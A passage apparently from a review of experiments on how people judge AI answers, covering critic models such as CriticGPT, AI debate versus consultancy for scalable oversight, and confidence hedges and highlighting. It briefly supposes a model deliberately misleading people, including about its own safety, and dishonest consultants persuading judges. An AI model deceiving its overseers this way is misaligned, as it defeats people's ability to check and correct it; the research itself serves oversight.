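Showing evidence on all three options gave the best result of any format in this section. It lowered agreement with wrong predictions by 21 points and with correct ones by 7, for a break-even accuracy of 76%. People also seem to have become better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones, since the rise in d′ is roughly two and a half times its standard error. Their stated probabilities were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.27 instead of 0.29, and they took no longer. The 76% makes the format look somewhat better than it is, because a person who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still pick the other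 wrong one.

In the second group, hiding the prediction was enough to produce almost the entire fall in agreement with wrong answers, from 74% to 54%. It also lowered agreement with correct answers by 23 points, and showing the evidence on the other price ranges restored 17 of those points. This makes it more likely that much of the change in the fact-checking experiment came from hiding the verdict rather than from adding the second argument.

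An AI's mistakes can still mislead readers when its prediction is hidden, because they can work out the prediction by adding up the evidence. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Le and colleagues report that everyone chose medium, but the actual price was high. When two price ranges had similar evidence, people noticed that the AI didn't clearly favor either and relied more on their own knowledge of houses.

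A preregistered experiment did not repeat this success. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. In the evaluative AI group, people could click one button for the evidence for a high income and another for the evidence against. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

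| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.154), but evaluative AI had the worst score, close to the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. It was also slower than a recommendation alone. Kornowicz does not report how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

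One likely reason for the difference is that people in the income experiment had to ask for the evidence. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened both sides for all four decisions. The people judging house prices saw evidence for at least one option from the start, according to Kornowicz. The income AI also gave a probability, which indicates how sure to be, while the house-price AI only named a price range. Evidence may be a good replacement for a bare verdict but a poor one for a well-judged probability. The income task also had only two options, so the evidence couldn't draw attention to a third.

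In Benk and Miller's experiment, people judged whether sets of words contained a theme. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold for saying that a theme was present close to that of people with no AI. People who got a recommendation had a lower threshold, and being able to explore alternatives as well did not undo this effect. Knowing more about the task made people better at detecting themes but did not stop the recommendation from lowering their threshold.

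Miller intended the idea for experienced professionals making rare, important decisions, but none of these experiments tested it with them. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still describes its practical development as at an early stage, with only a handful of working approaches. The paper proposes a system that ranks the options by weighing linked arguments for and against each. In its simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie with a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who disagreed could change the weight of an argument or add a new one.

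Unless the top options tie, such a ranking gives the reader an answer to accept, much as a recommendation does. Yin and colleagues regard it as the system's preference rather than a decision, but they have not tested whether people would treat it differently from a recommendation.

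## Critiques and debates between AI systems

A *critique* is AI-written text that points out possible faults in an AI answer. Unlike a two-sided explanation, which always includes a case against the answer, a critique names particular faults, and developers can build the model that writes it, called a critic, to produce nothing when it finds none. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and reply to each other before a person decides.

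Critiques and debates both come from research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't check unaided. Researchers mostly want reliable human ratings for training models, but someone rating an answer has to make the same judgment as someone deciding whether to use it.

### How a model finds faults

The simplest critic is an ordinary chatbot told to list the errors in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) went further and trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques. The critiques were of summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. In one example, a story about a hard-working king turns out to be about Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game.

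The same model learned to write summaries, criticize them and estimate whether a critique was helpful. The researchers made it find fault even with perfect summaries, so readers had to rely on the helpfulness score or their own judgment.

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model, ranked by helpfulness score. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had deliberately hidden. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults listed with critiques to be real, compared with 73% of those listed without them.

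People listed more faults when they had critiques, but the percentage of listed faults that were real hardly changed, so they must also have listed more false ones. Real faults rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that false ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

All of these summaries were flawed, so the comparison can't show how critiques affect people's judgment of a good summary. When people judged ordinary summaries written by the model, critiques raised the share they found fault with from 54% to 78% and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The critiques may have made people better at judging summaries or only more critical.

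OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built it from a GPT-4 model in four steps:

- Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
- The same contractors, who knew where the bugs were, ranked several critiques of the altered code.
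- A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the critic was rewarded for critiques that it predicted would rank highly.
- For each new piece of code, the critic drafted 28 critiques, and software picked the one with the highest value of *predicted quality + b × number of comments*.

A larger b produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented or trivial ones.

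CriticGPT shows the reader comments attached to particular lines of code. In one case, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would pass, as "/safedir2" would. But CriticGPT also objected that the code opened files only for reading, and the researchers cite this objection as an example of overstating an issue's severity.

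CriticGPT caught more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code than human reviewers did, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted those they disagreed with wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. Their reviews contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided reviewers.

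McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of the answers first rated flawless that poorly. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had criticized, and the contractors had just read an argument against them, so the two figures don't measure how much critiques improve judgment.

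A smaller experiment in the same paper did measure this. Contractors saw two programs for a difficult contest problem, one that worked and one that didn't, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. Critiques of both programs didn't significantly help them choose. The critic was an early version that wrote only one draft, so a better one might have helped. Still, the evidence shows that CriticGPT helps people list bugs, which is easier than choosing the right program.

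### False alarms

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a critic objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 30% of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic objects to 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 27 of the 90 correct ones. So 27 of the 35 answers it objects to, or 77%, are correct.

The critic is still fairly good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Its d′ is 1.37, compared with at most 0.95 for people in the fact-checking experiment. It raises so many false alarms because there are nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones. The absence of an objection is more informative than an objection, since only 2 of the 65 unflagged answers are wrong.

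If an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, a person who rejected every answer the critic objected to and accepted the rest would judge 71 correctly, compared with 90 if they accepted everything. The two approaches would do equally well if the AI's accuracy were 80 / (80 + 30), or about 73%.

People can do better by judging the objections themselves. But even if they recognized all 8 justified objections, they would also have to reject at least 20 of the 27 false ones to make fewer mistakes than by accepting every answer. Critiques therefore depend on objections being easier to check than answers. A programmer can confirm the warning about "/safedir" by thinking of one folder name, but a vague warning about security risks is no easier to check than the answer itself.

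Developers can also make the critic object less often. With the same d′ of 1.37, a critic that objected to 2% of correct answers would object to about 25% of wrong ones. In the table, k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one, and the last column assumes that people reject every answer the critic objects to.

| Per 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct | Wrong answers it objects to | Correct answers it objects to | Share of objections that are justified | Pays if k is above |
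|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that objects readily | 80 | 270 | 23% | 3.4 |
| Critic that objects rarely | 25 | 18 | 58% | 0.7 |

The critic that rarely objects misses three quarters of the wrong answers, but people have a reason to take its objections seriously. OpenAI similarly favored precision over recall in an automatic code reviewer that it trained as part of gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max, two coding models from 2025. On its alignment blog, the company argues that precision, the share of objections that are justified, matters more for usability than recall, the share of faults that the reviewer finds.

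### Why a model may miss its own errors

A model can sometimes find errors in its own answers because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize those summaries improved even faster.

If a model made a mistake because it lacked a fact, it will probably lack that fact as a critic too. A second copy of ChatGPT, asked to check the rice calculation, could easily have used the same wrong board size. A different model might have used the right size, but different models can also lack the same facts.

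Training can teach a critic to overlook some kinds of error. CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that contractors had added, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. The critic may also use less computation than the model that wrote the answer. For the contest problems, the researchers had ChatGPT make many attempts at each problem but asked for only one critique of each program. They suspect this is why the critic couldn't find the bugs.

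A model can also detect that an answer is bad without describing the fault. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models rated answers with how well they criticized them, and concluded that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. Critiques can also catch faults that a rating misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a separate model to classify whether code had been tampered with, and in the 10% of cases where it was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the added bug about 54% of the time. A low error score and a critique that finds no fault are therefore both weak evidence that an answer is correct.

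### When the model guides the checking

A model can suggest what to check instead of saying what is wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their second study, with 106 freelancers who each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, the invented language from their first study. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and its argument for it, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right; its actual accuracy was 75%.

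Half of the participants also got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer and ranked by priority. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the top question was about the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

The list didn't help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it (p = 0.19), and accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given 75%. In an exploratory analysis, the list made people move less towards GPT-4's answer when GPT-4 was right and made no difference when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what the intervention should do.

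Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true claims, so someone who checks them one by one may keep finding reasons to believe it. The lists could have encouraged this by directing people to GPT-4's claims, although experts also judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead research in a useful direction.

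Ten more people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer or the list. They averaged 73%, and two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had AI help. Ten people are too few to show that AI help lowered the others' scores, but people seem to have scored about as well after 20 minutes of research without it.

### Debate and consultancy

If a critique contains a false objection, the reader has to spot it alone, but in a debate the other side can reply. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the debater with the correct answer has an advantage even when the judge knows little about the subject.

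Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI or human expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. The debaters had the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and chose whether to accept a small penalty for another round. Most of the human debaters came from the debating team at New York University, and the AI debater was GPT-4.

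| | Judges right after a debate | Judges right after consultancy | When the consultant argued for the right answer | When the consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

The 88% is inferred from the other figures for human consultants. Judges did significantly better with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. There was no detectable difference in how well judges did with GPT-4 debaters and GPT-4 consultants. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges did well with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant, perhaps because its clumsy lies gave it away. Later models may be harder to catch. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4.5 persuaded students of false answers about as often as true ones.

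The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the mistakes after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater has an incentive to supply that evidence, but in 46% of the mistakes after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The experiment was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the participants changed over time.

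Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of task with language models as debaters, and repeated each debate with the sides swapped. Debate helped human judges here too. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, while stronger consultants led to less accurate ones, because judges agreed with stronger consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right.

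Rebuttal may matter less than hearing both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that showing an AI judge both arguments without rebuttals closed most of the gap in judge accuracy between consultancy and debate. Debates also need enough content to help judges. In 2022 experiments on the same stories, human judges gained nothing from debates of one or two turns.

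### Debates on disputed and unfamiliar facts

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the answer beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19, on which people often already have opinions, with 68 participants, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged a claim, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and judged it again. The debaters and consultants had relevant sources to cite.

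Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, who gave up a correct judgment in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For people with skeptical views, final accuracy was 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

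Combining the published results for consultancy shows that people agreed with about 84% of right consultants and 63% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.67. Judges of a debate don't know which answer the AI would have given, so if debate works equally well on questions that the AI gets right and wrong, they would agree with the AI 70% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, for a d′ of 1.05. Debate therefore seems to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as less inclined to agree with the AI.

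*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. People had to choose between two statements, for example that the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it had funded research into such flights and then given up. Each debater spoke three times, in up to 100 words.

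| | Right before | Right after | Of those wrong at first, corrected | Of those right at first, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

Consultancy corrected slightly more of the people who started out wrong than debate did, but it misled four times as large a share of those who started out right. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving accuracy. Debate improved accuracy and raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

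Accuracy rose significantly after participants read a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but the starting figure was unusually low and the final one is not clearly better than chance. Two other groups also answered before and after reading a debate, and then discussed it. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54% before the discussion began. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence that debate helped. The discussions produced little or no further improvement.

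Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judgments. When they put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues think debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably had most of the relevant information already.

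### An easy baseline to beat

In these experiments, Michael and colleagues randomly assigned consultants to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. They wanted to imitate the worst case, in which training has taught a model to sound right whether or not it is. The random assignment also means that a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only 50% of the time.

An AI that people use in practice may be right far more often than the consultants in the experiments, and trusting it would then give a much higher score. The next table shows estimates of how many good judgments people would make per 100 if the consultant were right more often, but people still agreed with right and wrong consultants at the same rates as in the experiments. The debate figures assume that debate works equally well on every question.

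| | Consultant right 50% of the time | Consultant right 70% of the time | Consultant right 90% of the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, science-fiction stories | 74 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, claims about COVID-19 | 61 | 70 | 79 | 70 |
| Accepting everything the consultant says | 50 | 70 | 90 | – |

Debate and consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for its own answer, would lead to equally many good judgments if the adviser were right about 86% of the time (for the human experts) or 70% of the time (for GPT-4o). With a more accurate adviser, people would make more good judgments under consultancy, even though they would still fall for many of the adviser's mistakes.

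Debate compares even less favorably in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. People would have done far better by copying either model's answers than they did after reading a debate.

A fairer baseline is *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it favors. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. No method beat it in their own two studies either.

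Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model. This strategy improves accuracy even if people can't spot bad arguments, but its advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

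Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide, though, if a model might deliberately mislead people on the questions that matter most. An AI could be right 95% of the time in general and still be wrong about its own safety. Someone with no reliable record for the kind of question at hand can't use the break-even formula, so a method that doesn't depend on trusting the AI is more useful. Debate was meant for this case, which is a reason to keep testing it against dishonest consultants as well as honest ones.

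Debate also needs at least one debater to have the facts. In the story experiments, both debaters had the full text and could show the judge genuine quotes from it. GPT-4o had sources on COVID-19. If two copies of a model share a false belief, the one assigned to defend the right answer may have no convincing argument for it.

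## Showing how uncertain the AI is

When a model lacks a fact, it often gives its answer a lower probability than it gives to answers it has learned well. An interface can show this uncertainty by displaying a percentage, adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure", highlighting doubtful words or having the AI decline to answer.

For an uncertainty signal to help, the AI must express more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong, and people must accept fewer of the uncertain answers without rejecting many more of the others.

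An AI is *calibrated* if the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone is not enough for users to tell correct answers from wrong ones, because an AI that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The AI's confidence also has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

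### Hedging every answer or only the doubtful ones

The invented AI from the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and people accept 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If the words "I'm not sure, but" raise their threshold for accepting an answer by one standard deviation, they accept 61% of the correct answers that carry this hedge and 32% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the AI flags 20 of every 100 answers as doubtful, of which 12 are wrong and 8 are correct.

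| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Good judgments per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | 78 |
| Hedge on every answer | 61% | 32% | 0.76 | 63 |
| Hedge on 20 answers picked at random | 84% | 62% | 0.69 | 75 |
| Hedge on the 20 doubtful answers | 87% | 47% | 1.21 | 80 |

Hedging every answer raises people's threshold for accepting an answer but doesn't change d′, the measure of how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, which is a hedge of this kind. Hedging only the doubtful answers raises d′ to 1.21. This improvement comes from the AI's choice of which answers to hedge, since people are no better at judging any single answer.

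The hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 38 points and of correct ones by 29, so it breaks even when 38 / (38 + 29), or 57%, of the answers that carry it are correct. Hedging every answer does harm because 80% of them are correct, while hedging only the doubtful ones helps because 40% of those are. A selective warning can therefore stay worthwhile as an AI improves, provided that the AI can still identify a group of answers that are wrong often enough.

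### What readers can infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's uncertainty from its answers and explanations. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. To measure the model's confidence on the exam questions, they used the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". People saw the answer and an explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

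The researchers scored both kinds of confidence by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

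If confidence follows bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the readers. Most of what the models' probabilities could have told people was missing from the explanations. (Explanations do sometimes give an error away by accident. In their 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues found less overreliance on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.)

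In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were in the answer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation). This fits the view that people judge explanations by shortcuts such as length.

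The researchers also varied the wording by instructing the models to say they were unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the judgments in which it happened to match. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and was a better guide to which answers were correct than it was with ordinary explanations.

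Nobody in the experiment used an AI that hedged reliably, so this is a simulation. People who used such an AI might learn to take its hedges more seriously or stop noticing them.

Matching the wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who don't have a better one. Across the exam experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

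### Percentages

A confidence percentage can come from the model's internal probabilities, from prompting the model for a confidence rating, or from asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. All three methods can give a high number to a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that prompted ratings are less accurate than percentages based on internal probabilities.

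Even a well-calibrated percentage may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions and, after each one, chose whether to keep it or use a simple AI's prediction instead. Some people also saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 it would be right about similar individuals. The researchers had checked that these numbers matched the AI's actual accuracy.

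People who saw the AI's confidence levels used them sensibly. They chose the AI's prediction more often than other people did when its confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. But their final decisions were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI had trouble with the same cases. When the AI's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same prediction themselves, so trusting it more changed little. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too. The AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence.

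A low confidence percentage is not enough by itself to justify overruling an AI. On a question with two options, even a calibrated AI's least confident answer is at least 50% likely to be right, because otherwise the AI would choose the other option. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, overruling it makes sense only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right on that case. Someone who is right 65% of the time on such cases should overrule an AI that is 60% confident, but not one that is 70% confident.

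A low confidence percentage helps most when people know something the AI doesn't or can look up the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried to give people such an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI in half of their groups. This lowered the AI's accuracy by only one percentage point, so people gained little from seeing it themselves.

More accurate decisions don't always mean that the AI's confidence percentages are right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people decided more accurately when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. That could happen if people had been rejecting too much good advice. If so, the inflated percentages would probably also have made them accept more of the AI's mistakes.

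Users also disagree about what a confidence figure means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

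Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people that also tested labels such as "high confidence" and matching language. The displays slightly changed how people perceived a response, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. The experiment measured perceptions such as trust, so it does not show whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers.

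### Hedges in words

Software can choose a hedge to match the model's confidence, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, or the model can write one unprompted. Unprompted hedges have been unreliable. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research on earlier models whose expressions of doubt were a poor guide to whether they were wrong.

Their own experiment tested the second requirement, whether people act on a hedge. In it, 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most saw answers, with links to sources, that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems" for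 another.

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time and nearly all of these people searched the internet instead.

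An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the AI was right. The acceptance rates below follow from the published accuracy figures:

| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
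| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so comparisons between groups are rough. Even so, people in the first-person group accepted about 15 points fewer wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, and no fewer correct ones, which passes the test. The experiment could have missed a small drop in correct answers accepted, but if the true drop were 2 points, the break-even accuracy would still be 88%.

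This result is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was correct. In the worked example, random hedges make people's judgments worse, but people there can only accept or reject an answer. People in this experiment could also check it. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own internet search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it did not. The hedge seems to have worked like a forcing function by prompting people to look for evidence.

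People in the first-person group also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge, possibly because they took "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weak system. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of them cited its limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges).

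In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of correct answers by 12, for a break-even accuracy of about 57%. In the first-person group, it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of correct answers by 3, for a break-even accuracy of 74%. Either kind of hedge would work better if it appeared mainly on wrong answers.

Other words in a reply can weaken the effect of a hedge. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found in nine studies with 450 people that a warm opening such as "I'm happy to help!" made people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more. A friendly greeting could therefore undo some of the benefit of matching hedges to the model's confidence.

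### Highlighting doubtful words

A long answer can contain nine correct claims and one false one, and a single percentage or hedge does not show which claim is false. Highlighting marks the doubtful part. It is usually based on the *generation probability*, the probability that the model gave to each word as it wrote it.

A word's generation probability measures how predictable the word was, not how likely it is to be right. When a model names a new variable in a computer program, many names would do, so each has a low probability even though none is a mistake. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers correct programs written by Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and compared two ways of highlighting the code. One program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. Highlighting by generation probability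 marked ordinary, correct words such as "class" and "return". The second method, which predicted what a programmer would change, marked only the "0".

| | Minutes per task (limit 10) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 9.3 | 38% |
| By generation probability | 9.6 | 30% |
| By predicted changes | 8.6 | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the tool highlighted code they were predicted to change than when it highlighted code by generation probability, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting by generation probability had no benefit over no highlighting. The researchers had based the predictions on watching nine other programmers correct the same programs. The result therefore shows what a good signal could do, but a tool in everyday use would have to predict changes to code that nobody has corrected yet.

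Highlighting has worked well when the uncertainty signal was good and answers were easy to check. In an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to compare the cargo space and length of cars. One group saw no highlighting. A second saw measurements in red if their generation probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green. All groups did about equally well on two routine comparisons. On a third comparison, where the tool's first reply was often wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green.

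The improvement came mostly from people who noticed the red highlighting and asked a second question. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison at once, 15 of the 31 with highlighting asked a useful second question on the hard task, compared with 2 of the 19 without it. On a routine task, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so. People with highlighting therefore checked mainly when there was an error to find.

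The researchers made both requirements easy to meet. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first on the hard task, so its mistakes tended to appear in red and a second query could draw on correct figures. Outside the laboratory, a model that lacks a fact may repeat its wrong answer when asked again.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty signals as current methods produce them, errors included. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw improbable words shaded in red. The acceptance rates are the published estimates:

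| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

Shading doubtful words was meant as a warning, but it made people agree with the AI significantly more often, by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong. The small rise in d′, a measure of how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, could easily be due to chance, and other figures in the same paper show no rise. The bar appears to have made people worse at telling them apart, though that could also be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

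People who saw the diagram clicked on fewer of the AI's links and searched the web less than people who saw no uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram let people judge the answer without outside sources. If so, people used the diagram instead of checking, whereas hedges led them to check more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

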